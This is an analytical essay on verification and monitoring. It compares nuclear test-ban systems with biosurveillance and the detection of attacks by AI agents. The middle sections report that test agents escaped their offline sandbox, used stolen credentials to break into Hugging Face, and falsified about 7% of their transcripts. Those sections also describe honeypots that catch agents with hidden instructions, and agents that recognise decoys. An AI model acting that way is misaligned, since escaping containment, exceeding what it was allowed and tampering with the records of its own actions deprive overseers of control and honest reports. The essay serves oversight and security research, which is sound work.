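Since 2003 the United States has run a network of biological sensors called BioWatch, with air samplers in more than 30 metropolitan areas. Pumps draw air through filters, which staff usually collect once a day. Laboratories then test the filters for DNA from a short list of microbes, including those that cause anthrax and tularemia. The test, called PCR, copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to measure. Results arrive roughly 12 to 36 hours after a release, so people who had inhaled anthrax could in principle start antibiotics before they fell ill.

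Distinguishing an attack from microbes already in the environment turned out to be the hard part. Soil contains harmless relatives of the target microbes, and some share the stretch of DNA that the test copies. Some of the targets also live in the wild. In September 2005, samplers around the National Mall in Washington picked up traces of the tularemia bacterium on the weekend of a large demonstration, but health officials found no resulting illness. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 149 positive results between 2003 and 2014, about one a month, none of them from an attack.

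Some officials objected to calling these false alarms, because the DNA was really there. That defends the laboratories' work, but it doesn't help a mayor decide whether to hand out antibiotics. After a year or two of monthly alarms with no attack, it is sensible to wait for more evidence before responding to the next one, but waiting uses up the time the samplers were meant to save.

In 2011 a National Academies committee reviewing BioWatch called for more rigorous testing of the system and closer links with public health agencies. In 2015, twelve years after the program began, the GAO concluded that the Department of Homeland Security had no reliable information about which attacks BioWatch could detect, and it advised the department not to upgrade the system until it had that information. The CTBTO can check its seismometers against earthquakes and mine blasts every day, but BioWatch has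 no regular anthrax releases on which to test its detectors.

Sequencing could solve part of the problem. In November 2025 CASPER found mumps downstream of an international airport, and its genome exactly matched a vaccine strain that the United States doesn't use. SecureBio inferred that someone had been vaccinated shortly before flying in. A test for one short stretch of the genome might have shown only that mumps was present. But even a complete genome can't show whether a natural strain of the tularemia bacterium came from a field or an attacker's sprayer.

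### Infection as the first signature

BioWatch has a chance of detecting an attack before anyone is ill only if the attacker releases a large enough cloud near a sampler. An attacker using a contagious virus doesn't need a cloud, since one infected traveler can start an outbreak. The first detectable sign of such a virus outside the laboratory is usually an infection.

After a nuclear test, governments normally have time to respond before anyone uses the weapon. The biological equivalent would be an experiment that shows whether a virus can spread between hosts. Such an experiment is small and takes place indoors, and a well-run laboratory filters its air and sterilizes its waste. By the time CASPER could detect the virus, the attack or accident would already have happened.

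Where a virus is detected also reveals little about who was responsible. Unlike an underground nuclear test, a virus detected in Chicago could have come from any laboratory in the world, or from an animal. Sampling further up the sewer can narrow down where the infected people live, but this locates the victims rather than the attacker. The genome may contain clues to how the virus was made, but a competent attacker could copy another laboratory's methods. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense concluded that the United States is "still not fully ready" to determine who is behind the next biological attack.

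Early warning is still valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every week, an alarm four weeks earlier comes when there are a sixteenth as many infections. In 2013 Israel's sewage monitoring found poliovirus in the town of Rahat, and mass vaccination stopped the outbreak before any child was paralyzed. Israel already had a vaccine, but nobody would have one for a new virus, so governments would use the extra weeks to isolate cases, restrict travel and start vaccine development sooner.

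*The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S.* (Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues, 2025) puts the net benefit of the existing American sewage-monitoring network at nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic like COVID-19, or about $500 billion for 340 million people. If the full observatory brought the same benefit, it would pay for itself with one such pandemic every 33 to 100 years, depending on its cost. This comparison favors the observatory, because the existing network is much cheaper and would already provide some of the benefit.

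The value of sequencing sewage also depends on what doctors would notice anyway. If 2,000 people in a city caught a virus that put 5% of them in hospital, doctors would see 100 unusual patients, and a good hospital might raise the alarm before sequencing detected the virus. Sequencing should help most with a virus that spreads for a long time without symptoms, as HIV did for years before anyone recognized it.

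An alarm also has to lead to action. Chinese scientists had identified the new coronavirus by 7 January 2020, but the authorities didn't close off Wuhan until 23 January. If infections were doubling every four days, they grew 16-fold in those 16 days. A faster sensor can't make up for that kind of delay, and an ambiguous wastewater reading could easily prolong it.

### A test ban for pandemic viruses

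Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist whose laboratory started the observatory, has also proposed trying to stop dangerous viruses from becoming known. Esvelt (2021) testified to the US House of Representatives that research to predict which viruses could cause a pandemic was a greater immediate threat to national security than anything else in the life sciences.

Esvelt reasons that many people can already assemble a virus from a published genetic sequence but don't know which sequence would start a pandemic. Scientists who identify one and publish the result give them that information. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a 2022 paper for GCSP, a security policy institute in Geneva, he estimated that more than 1,000 people could then make the virus. One person with a list of such viruses could start several pandemics at once.

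He therefore proposed a "pandemic test-ban treaty". It would prohibit experiments that show whether a virus could cause a pandemic, such as tests of how well a little-known animal virus infects human cells or passes between laboratory animals. Researchers could still develop vaccines and study viruses that already circulate among people. The parallel with nuclear testing is fairly close, since both kinds of test show whether a weapon would work.

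Scientists who look for such viruses argue that finding them early lets people prepare vaccines. Esvelt thinks a ban would not slow beneficial advances. That seems too confident, because some of those vaccines might be useful. The stronger argument for the ban is that vaccines take months or years to test and distribute, while anyone who can make the virus could use the published result immediately.

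No sensor network could verify this treaty, because the prohibited experiments use the same cells, animals and equipment as permitted ones and are dangerous because of the knowledge they produce. Inspectors would have to read laboratory notebooks and interview staff, and even then they might disagree about an experiment's purpose.

Verification may matter less here than for nuclear tests. Esvelt worries mainly about research that is published openly, and governments could find much of it by reading grant applications and journals. A secret state program could ignore the ban, but it would presumably not publish a list of usable viruses. Companies that make DNA to order offer another point of control, somewhat like the few factories that make AI chips. Esvelt estimates that universal screening of their orders could cut unauthorized access to dangerous sequences more than 100-fold.

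The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has the same difficulty. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and no organization like the CTBTO. Its negotiators saw no practical way to distinguish a weapons program from legitimate work, because a fermenter that grows a vaccine strain can also grow a weapon. Governments spent the second half of the 1990s drafting a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets and American biodefense work.

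In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI-based system to verify the convention. The commentary *The Invisible Inspectors* describes monitoring methods that such a system might combine, including biosensors in air and water and analysis of scientific papers, DNA orders, equipment purchases and funding. Most of these methods would track what scientists and companies do, which is the kind of surveillance the test-ban network avoids. They would also be more likely than the biosensors to find a weapon before anyone used it.

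## Detecting attacks by AI agents

A contagious virus has to shed genetic material somewhere, but an attack over the internet may leave no trace outside the computers involved. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses a step, carries it out with software tools and reacts to the result. An agent that breaks into a company's systems produces network traffic and log entries, as legitimate users do, but no heat, gas or vibration that would set the attack apart.

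### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. It had disabled some safeguards for the test and relied on keeping the agents off the internet. The agents got onto the internet anyway and targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of material that would help them pass the test. They broke into its internal network using login credentials they found online and flaws in Hugging Face's software.

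In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an improvised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The table shows who noticed what, based on OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from a blog post by Dubach.

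| Date | Who noticed | From which record | What they concluded or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | Alert about a scan of its research network | Traced it to a test and let the test run |
| 5 July | OpenAI | Alert after a shared server failed | Found that agents had taken control of the server; resumed testing on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | Its own security logs, sorted by an AI model | Found an intruder and cut off access |
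| 16 July | Hugging Face | More than 17,000 logged events | Announced an attack by AI agents, model unknown |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Alert about unusual account activity | Traced it to a test, with no known link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Both | Stolen credentials and an outside account that appeared in both investigations | OpenAI's agents were the likely attackers |

Hugging Face detected the attack by itself, but the agents had been inside its production systems since 11 July, a Saturday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

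Identifying the attacker took another week. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had accessed its data. OpenAI began its own investigation only after an alert about agents attacking its internal systems, which it says played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

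If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection. The attribution also depended on the responsible company searching its own files and reporting what it found, which a criminal group would not have done. Hugging Face had already reported the unknown intruder to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

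More sensitive alarms would not have solved the main problem at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several earlier signs or failed to act on them. The alert of 27 June was correct, and the staff who investigated it found that the agents were exchanging messages through a shared server, but they decided that the test could continue.

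OpenAI took longer to learn of a second case. Its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people, in June 2026. The company found out in August, at least a month later, compared with nine days after the start of the Hugging Face break-in. An outside network of sensors like the IMS would have had nothing to measure, because any evidence was in the logs of the portal or of OpenAI, and somebody had to look for it there.

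### Listening at unused addresses

The internet has something like environmental sensors, called network telescopes. Each is a large block of internet addresses that nobody uses. No legitimate user has a reason to contact these addresses, so any traffic they receive comes from a mistake, a program searching for vulnerable machines, or the side effects of an attack elsewhere. The operator can record all of this traffic without reading anyone's correspondence.

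Telescopes work well against programs that search at random. Suppose one covers 1/256 of all addresses in the older and still common numbering system, IPv4. The probability that it receives at least one of *n* random probes is

1 − (255/256)ⁿ

which is 32% after 100 probes and 98% after 1,000. A worm that spreads by trying random addresses would give itself away within seconds.

An agent that already knows its target sends no random probes for even a large telescope to record. OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face because of what they expected to find there. They did scan for machines in June, but the scan was inside OpenAI's own network, where no outside telescope could have recorded it. IPv6, the newer numbering system, has so many addresses that searching them at random is pointless, so even crude attacks wouldn't produce the random probes that telescopes detect.

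Defenders also can't easily use a network telescope to distinguish an AI agent from the older automated programs that constantly scan the internet. To tell them apart, defenders have to get the visitor to do something more revealing.

### Decoys for AI agents

A honeypot is a decoy computer system made to look vulnerable so that its owner can watch attackers break in. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one designed to detect AI agents. The researchers set up decoys at ten internet addresses and hid instructions in the text that the decoys displayed, such as a request to enter a particular command before doing anything else. An AI model may follow such a request, which a conventional program would ignore.

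A human might obey the instruction too, so the researchers also measured how fast the visitor responded. The AI agents they tested typically replied within 1.7 seconds, and people need longer to read and type. Response time is not enough by itself either, because most conventional programs also respond within 1.7 seconds.

In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, eight of them from potential AI agents. In one of the eight, the visitor often paused for more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably human.

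If one in a million ordinary attempts passed the hidden-instruction test by accident, the test would produce about eight false detections. Reworr and Volkov didn't measure the test's error rate on real traffic, and could hardly have done so without knowing who the visitors were.

The method can also miss real agents. Developers now train models to ignore instructions hidden in the material they read, so a well-trained agent would pass as an ordinary program. The decoys were cheap public servers, which a careful attacker with a specific target has no reason to visit. They also weren't designed to detect human hackers who use AI for part of the work. The trial ended by January 2025, so its count is very weak evidence of how common such attacks are now.

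Agents can also recognize decoys (honeypots). *Honeyval* (2026) had hacking agents judge whether web applications were real, and they flagged every type of decoy more often than they wrongly flagged genuine applications. Decoys that used a language model to generate their responses were harder to spot than those that followed fixed rules. More capable agents weren't clearly better at spotting decoys, and a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, did well, so an attacker doesn't need one of the strongest models to avoid them.

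Better decoys might have worked in July. OpenAI's agents collected credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, including 14 in one public dataset. If Hugging Face had planted a fake credential among them, its first use would have been a strong warning with few innocent explanations, though it wouldn't have revealed who was using the credential.

### Identifying the model

Newer decoys try to identify the AI model behind an attack. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoys that offer something an attacker wants, such as access keys, but ask for information first. The defender sees only what reaches the decoy, and identifies the model as follows:

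1. The decoy asks the agent to name its model, as though this were a normal part of connecting. If the answer is a plausible model name, the defender accepts it.
2. The decoy also makes the agent write some text, for example a note explaining why it needs the keys.
3. If the agent gave no usable name, software counts short sequences in the text and compares them with averages for known models. It picks the closest match.

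Each request is rated by how little the answers of different models overlap. The score is 0 if every model answers in the same way and 1 if their answers never overlap, in which case a single answer identifies the model.

Other requests help identify the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. For instance, some harnesses hide passwords from the model. If the decoy supplies a password and the agent tries to log in with a masked version, the defender knows that the harness hides passwords.

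The method correctly identified which of 15 models an agent used in 90% to 92% of cases, depending on the decoy, and which of four harnesses it used in 92%. Random guessing would have been right in about 7% and 25% of cases, respectively. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false name, the names became useless for identifying them, but their writing style still helped.

These are good results for a laboratory test, but they don't justify a public accusation. Suppose one model carries out 1% of real attacks, and the method is wrong 10% of the time, with its errors spread evenly across the other 14 candidates. The likelihood ratio for a match to that model is then 0.9 / (0.1 / 14), or 126. Prior odds of 1 to 99 become about 1.3 to 1, so the match would be right only 56% of the time. When it relies on writing style, the method also always picks the closest model it knows, so it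 could mistake a model it has never seen for a known one.

An error could have serious consequences. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) predicts that if the agents had used a Chinese company's model, the incident would have been "an international crisis".

Even correctly matching an attack to a model may reveal little about who was responsible. Hugging Face analyzed the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it ran on its own computers. If an attack had come from those computers, a perfect fingerprint would have pointed to the model's Chinese developer, which had nothing to do with it.

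### A short list that gets longer

Attribution is easier when there are few possible suspects, as with nuclear tests, and there are still few for attacks that use the most capable AI models. ORF Middle East, the regional branch of an Indian think tank, writes that only a few hundred approved organizations have access to the American models that are best at hacking. If investigators trace an attack to one of these models, its developer can search its records for the customer responsible, or discover that the attack came from the developer itself.

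An AI agent's developer can also be the first to notice an attack. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code agent to target about 30 organizations, and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind it. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) report that AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

This advantage disappears with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't see how people use them or withdraw copies, and users can often train away the safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, measured how quickly open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer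 simulated attacks against a company network, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-guarded company. But they suggest how long the list of suspects for an attack might stay short. Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were unusually large advances in hacking ability. If open models trailed these two by the same gap, they would catch up between August and November. AISI warns that its measurements can't predict whether this will happen.

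Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and agrees with the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that governments can no longer keep such abilities out of malicious hands. That seems right for any given level of ability after a delay of some months. But the best models at any moment may still have few users, so a sufficiently advanced attack could again narrow the list of possible attackers.

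On 16 July, Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model, so it already faced the longer list of possible sources. Even the short list of the few leading developers didn't help much, because nobody had checked it. If Hugging Face had sent the stolen credentials to those developers that day, OpenAI might have found the credentials in its records before 20 July.

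### Who holds the records

Investigators found the evidence about the July attack in several companies' records. OpenAI had the agents' messages and transcripts, Hugging Face had its security logs, and the agents had stored files with a third company. Hugging Face later published a timeline of about 17,600 actions. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company as saying it recovered the actions from logs the agents left on a "code sandbox", a rented space for running programs.

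An attacker can deliberately spread the evidence by giving each AI model a harmless-looking part of the job. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an attack on Mexican government bodies and water utilities that used both OpenAI's models and Claude, so neither developer would have seen the whole operation in its own records. A network sensor wouldn't have solved this, because encryption normally hides everything except which computers are communicating, when, and how much they send.

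Developers can look for such attacks only by examining what customers type and what the models do for them, usually with automated filters. The same records contain medical questions, private letters and companies' source code. Sharing them more widely to piece together an attack that was split into parts lets more people read them. Honeypots avoid most of this privacy problem because ordinary customers don't use them, but they record only the attacks that reach them.

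The filters also produce false alarms. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' filters blocked the requests because the logs contained many real attack commands. A person investigating a break-in can submit nearly the same text as a person planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 partly for this reason. Running it in-house also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. Those credentials are a good reason not to send such logs to 153 governments, the way the CTBTO sends seismic data.

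Outside investigators depend on the company that holds the records. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI, where they had access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Because of the volume of material, they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

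The agents had also tried to falsify the evidence. They worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless OpenAI also keeps logs that the agents couldn't reach. The agents were helping to write the record of their own actions, whereas falsifying a seismic record takes a separate effort by whoever controls the station.

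Even these records didn't show conclusively why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to the test, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these investigations would need deep access and could take weeks or months.

### How much computing an attack needs

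Software agents run on physical chips, and thousands of agents working at once need a lot of them. A monitor might therefore hope to detect a large attack by the power it uses and the heat it produces, as it might detect a hidden data center. The prices of AISI's simulated attacks give a rough idea of how much computing is involved.

In each run, the model could process 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Suppose the price of a run equals the cost of renting H100 chips at $2 an hour, and each chip uses 1.2 kilowatts including cooling, which matches the figure of 6 megawatts for 5,000 chips. The table shows what 1,000 such runs would need if an attacker completed them in a 60-hour weekend.

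| Model | Price of one run | H100s for 1,000 runs | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 10 | 12 kW |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 380 | 460 kW |
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | 710 | 850 kW |

All three estimates are far below the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellites start to find data centers reliably. An attacker using GLM-5.2 would have to complete about 22,000 runs over the weekend to reach that level. The estimates could easily be several times too high or too low, since sellers add a profit or sometimes accept a loss, and OpenAI let some of its agents work for much longer than its products allow. But even with ten times as many tokens per run, 1,000 runs of GLM-5.2 would need less than 5 megawatts.

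A larger attack might be no easier to recognize. OpenAI's test involved tens of thousands of agents, most of which never joined the attack. To an outside observer, the agents' computing load would have looked like any other work at an AI company. An attacker could also rent chips from several cloud providers or use stolen accounts. Locating the chips would then lead investigators to a provider or another victim, whereas locating North Korea's tests identified the government responsible.

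The need for chips limits how many attacks someone can run at once. It also gives cloud providers a reason to check who is renting hundreds of chips at short notice, although many of those customers will be ordinary businesses. Neither the limit nor the checks help much against a small attack that does great damage. One run of DeepSeek V4-Pro costs about as much as a cup of coffee, and one run may be enough if the agent has found a working password for a hospital or a power company.

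## Proposals for an AI monitoring network modeled on the test ban

Researchers who want to adapt nuclear verification to AI have mostly focused on large-scale training, because it needs buildings, power and thousands of specialized chips. They draw on both the sensors and the history of the test-ban network. Scientists from rival states designed and tested its seismic part before their governments negotiated the treaty.

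### Twenty years of preparation

The idea of a standing group with a political mandate came from two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman. According to Console's *The GSE Story* (2025), they concluded after a meeting of experts in Geneva in July 1973 that occasional meetings would achieve nothing.

In July 1976 the negotiating forum that later became the Conference on Disarmament set up the Group of Scientific Experts to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links for sharing their data, and the centers that would process the data. Experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, East and West Germany, India and Pakistan took part in the early sessions.

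The group's first report, in 1978, proposed that stations routinely send a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and send the full recording only on request. At the time, analysts read the measurements off seismograms by eye and sent them by telex.

The group then ran three worldwide trials, GSETT-1, GSETT-2 and GSETT-3. The table is based on the account by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*.

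| Trial | Dates | Stations | What they shared | Data centers | What changed afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | October–December 1984 | 75 in 37 countries | Basic measurements | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) | More work on equipment and common standards |
| GSETT-2 | April–June 1991 | 60 in 34 countries | Measurements and parts of the full recordings | The same three and Canberra | One data center instead of several |
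| GSETT-3 | January 1995–early 2000 | 133 in 60 countries by the end | Continuous recordings from primary stations, others on request | Arlington | Software and procedures went to Vienna |

The trials let the group find a bad design before it went into a treaty. In 1991, four data centers analyzed the recordings separately and took turns merging the results into one list of events. That experience convinced the group that the real system should have a single center.

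The software from the second trial also wasn't good enough for the third. Older programs grouped signals into events by starting from an assumed location and searching for combinations of signals that fitted it. NORSAR had developed a simpler method in 1989. It covers the globe with a grid of points, calculates when a signal from each point would reach each station, and declares an event when enough signals match. The third trial used a version with 2,562 starting points.

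The third trial continued after governments signed the treaty in 1996, while the CTBTO built its own data center. The trial's data center in Arlington had about 50 full-time staff, and the United States paid its estimated cost of $30 million a year.

### How rival states worked together

For the group's first ten years, the Soviet Union and its allies preferred to move in small steps, and for many years Soviet experts didn't attend technical workshops outside Geneva. This changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In July 1986 the Soviet ambassador suggested using full digital recordings, which the group had struggled to agree on. Chinese experts visited NORSAR's seismic arrays that September, and Soviet experts visited in 1987.

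A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and some American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit. In 1988 the two superpowers ran an experiment in which each set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site while the other's instruments measured it there. The yields were similar, but a Norwegian array recorded a magnitude of 5.1 for the American explosion and 6.9 for the Soviet one. Once seismologists allowed for Nevada's energy-absorbing rock, a magnitude that had looked like evidence of cheating was consistent with the limit. Ringdal and colleagues write that the dispute over yields then ended.

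They credit the group's success to trust among its members and a favorable political climate. Ringdal was its secretary for all 20 years, so he may overstate the role of trust. The group couldn't have caused Gorbachev's change of policy, and it spent a decade waiting for something like it. Its achievement was to have most of a working seismic system ready when negotiations began in 1994, which helps explain why they took less than three years.

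### Three inspections or seven

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tried to agree on a complete test ban much earlier. At a 1958 conference in Geneva, their experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, but they recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). The network was supposed to identify 90% of the earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Someone would have to inspect the sites of the other 10%, which Soviet experts put at about 20 events a year and American experts at about 100.

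By early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, treats this as a warning for anyone designing limits on AI. He points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

The 1958 estimates show that science could do little to settle how many inspections were enough. If one of 100 suspicious events in a year was a secret test, inspectors choosing at random would have a 3% chance of picking it with three inspections and a 7% chance with seven. With 20 suspicious events, the chances would be 15% and 35%. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, but governments would still have to judge whether a 35% chance of catching a cheat was enough.

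The negotiators settled for a treaty that banned tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed them underground. Barth, a historian of science, gives more weight to technical causes of the failure, since the two countries had disagreed in 1959 over how to detect small underground explosions. Both explanations seem partly right. Richards and Zavales found that by the late 1960s seismology had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, yet a complete ban took almost 30 more years. Poor sensors may explain the failure in 1963 but not most of the delay. Meanwhile, governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

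### A clean record from few attempts

Supporters of AI agreements can point to a good record since then. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how states have verified agreements that stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, agreements that limit American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. He found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each kind of agreement. For test bans, that system is the IMS.

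Weaker monitoring systems have failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, used to focus on the facilities that governments declared. It repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system considerably.

Baker refers only to "known" failures, and he counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations in each category. If there were three attempts, a system that caught only 60% of cheats would still have about a one in five chance of catching all three. There is even less evidence about the IMS, because Baker found no clear violation of any test ban, and North Korea's tests don't count because it never signed the treaty. He was writing before the United States accused China over the 2020 event at Lop Nur, which the network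 recorded but couldn't identify.

Baker's argument about AI takes the likely objections one at a time and looks for a nuclear precedent.

- Companies and governments will worry about spies. But nearly all states agreed to disclose where their civilian nuclear facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.
- Checking chips will cost money. By his rough calculations, inspections of large data centers would cost no more than governments already accept for nuclear facilities, or about the same.
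- There is no precedent for inspecting AI. But every one of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA's inspectors, for example, started with research reactors.

Baker concludes that an AI agreement would be manageable if researchers first developed secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing what runs on them, and if governments set up a limited system that they could expand quickly. His argument is fairly persuasive about each objection separately but less so about all of them together, since states accepted the nuclear burdens out of fear of nuclear war, and he noted that AI security was a lower priority.

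### The Global AI Monitoring Network

A proposal modeled more directly on the IMS came out of a two-day research event with about 60 participants at Uppsala University in April 2026. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, used a database of 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015.

Some treaties leave inspections to an international organization, and others have their members inspect each other. Under a 1987 missile treaty, for example, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Mutual inspection works between two countries but becomes unmanageable among a hundred. A comparison of treaties found that international organizations did the inspecting in 47.4% of cases under multilateral treaties and 4.9% under bilateral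 ones. These organizations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensor stations, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

That ratio probably rests on few cases. The published percentages would fit 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones, for a total of only 21 involving an international organization. Some of those would come from the same treaty or organization, so they aren't independent examples. The comparison also can't show that international inspectors lead to remote monitoring, since treaties about nuclear material or nuclear explosions may suit both.

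Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organization whose main source of information would be a "Global AI Monitoring Network". Inspectors would visit a site when the network detected an anomaly or a government requested an inspection, and would routinely visit the most important facilities. The table sorts the four data sources they suggest.

| Source | Type of evidence | What it could show | Who holds it |
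|---|---|---|---|
| Power-grid data | Physical measurement | How much electricity a site uses | The utility |
| Semiconductor exports | Trade record | Where chips were sent | Exporters and customs offices |
| Traffic to cloud AI services | Record of use | When and how heavily customers use AI models | The cloud provider |
| Voluntary telemetry | Mainly a record of use | What a data center's equipment reports about its own activity | The owner |

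Of these four sources, only the power data measure a physical trace, and they come from a company that the suspected government may control. A seismometer in Kazakhstan can record an explosion in China, but none of the four sources can detect activity across a border in that way. Export records come closest, because the country that sold the chips has its own copy. Satellites can observe a country from outside, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues want the treaty to protect states' right to use them, but they aren't on the list for the shared network.

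The records of use are further from the test-ban model. Collecting traffic to cloud services means watching people and companies that use AI for many different purposes, even if the monitors see only patterns and not messages. Traffic monitoring would also miss a cluster that its owner had disconnected from the internet. Telemetry reveals more about training, but a violator could choose not to share it.

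Records can make physical measurements more useful, though. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report explains that inspectors with temporary access could learn which patterns of power use and network activity go with permitted work at a particular data center, then monitor those patterns from outside. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI.) Detectors in isotope plants' chimneys similarly help analysts interpret distant xenon readings. The method would fail if the owner disguised one kind of work as another, which MIRI acknowledges is hard to rule out.

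### Inspections without an accusation

The most original part of the Uppsala proposal is that an unusual reading would automatically start an inspection, without anyone having to make an accusation. This is meant to address the problem that governments rarely demand a formal inspection of a country with a powerful ally. The CTBTO, by contrast, leaves judgments about violations to its members.

An automatic trigger would need an extremely low rate of false alarms. There may be 1,325 or more data centers above 10 megawatts. If the network checked each one once a day and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless readings, it would order about 480 unnecessary inspections a year. To bring that down to seven, the number Washington wanted in 1963, it could wrongly flag only one in about 69,000 readings. A sensible version might first ask the owner for an explanation, but that would give a violator time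 to prepare.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues list other weaknesses in the comparison. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a model's abilities are dangerous, not just detect a substance. People qualified to do this can earn $500,000 to $3 million a year at AI companies, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 as international inspectors. AI also changes on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so the inspectors' procedures would need constant revision.

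Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, uses the IAEA as a precedent rather than the test-ban network. The IAEA relies heavily on what governments declare, which it compares with its own inspections and with public information. Krawec examined 24 of its tools and considers a public database of AI news, company announcements, patents and chip shipments the easiest to copy soon, because researchers could build it without any government's permission. A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data center would be much more useful for finding missing chips, but Krawec rates it as hardly feasible at present because no organization has the power to demand one.

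### Daley's three warnings

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, doubts that better monitoring will necessarily make agreement easier. He imagines a deal requiring the US and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and to let each other monitor it. Neither country would have to stop developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

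His first premise is that access which reassures one side also reveals the other's secrets. To check that a training run stayed below the limit, monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are doing. The monitors could then work out how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, which facilities do military work and how a leading company trains its models.

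AI differs most from nuclear testing in how much of the useful monitoring data could expose secrets. Seismic data reveal little beyond the event itself, but radioactive particles can reveal secrets, which may be why Russia apparently stopped stations from transmitting data after the Nyonoksa accident. Daley's premise therefore holds for a fairly small part of the test ban's data, but it would apply to most of the useful data in an AI agreement.

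The second premise is that better analysis makes the problem worse. A seemingly harmless list of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computing is when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and power data. Governments also have to consider what a rival could learn from stored data with the software available in ten years.

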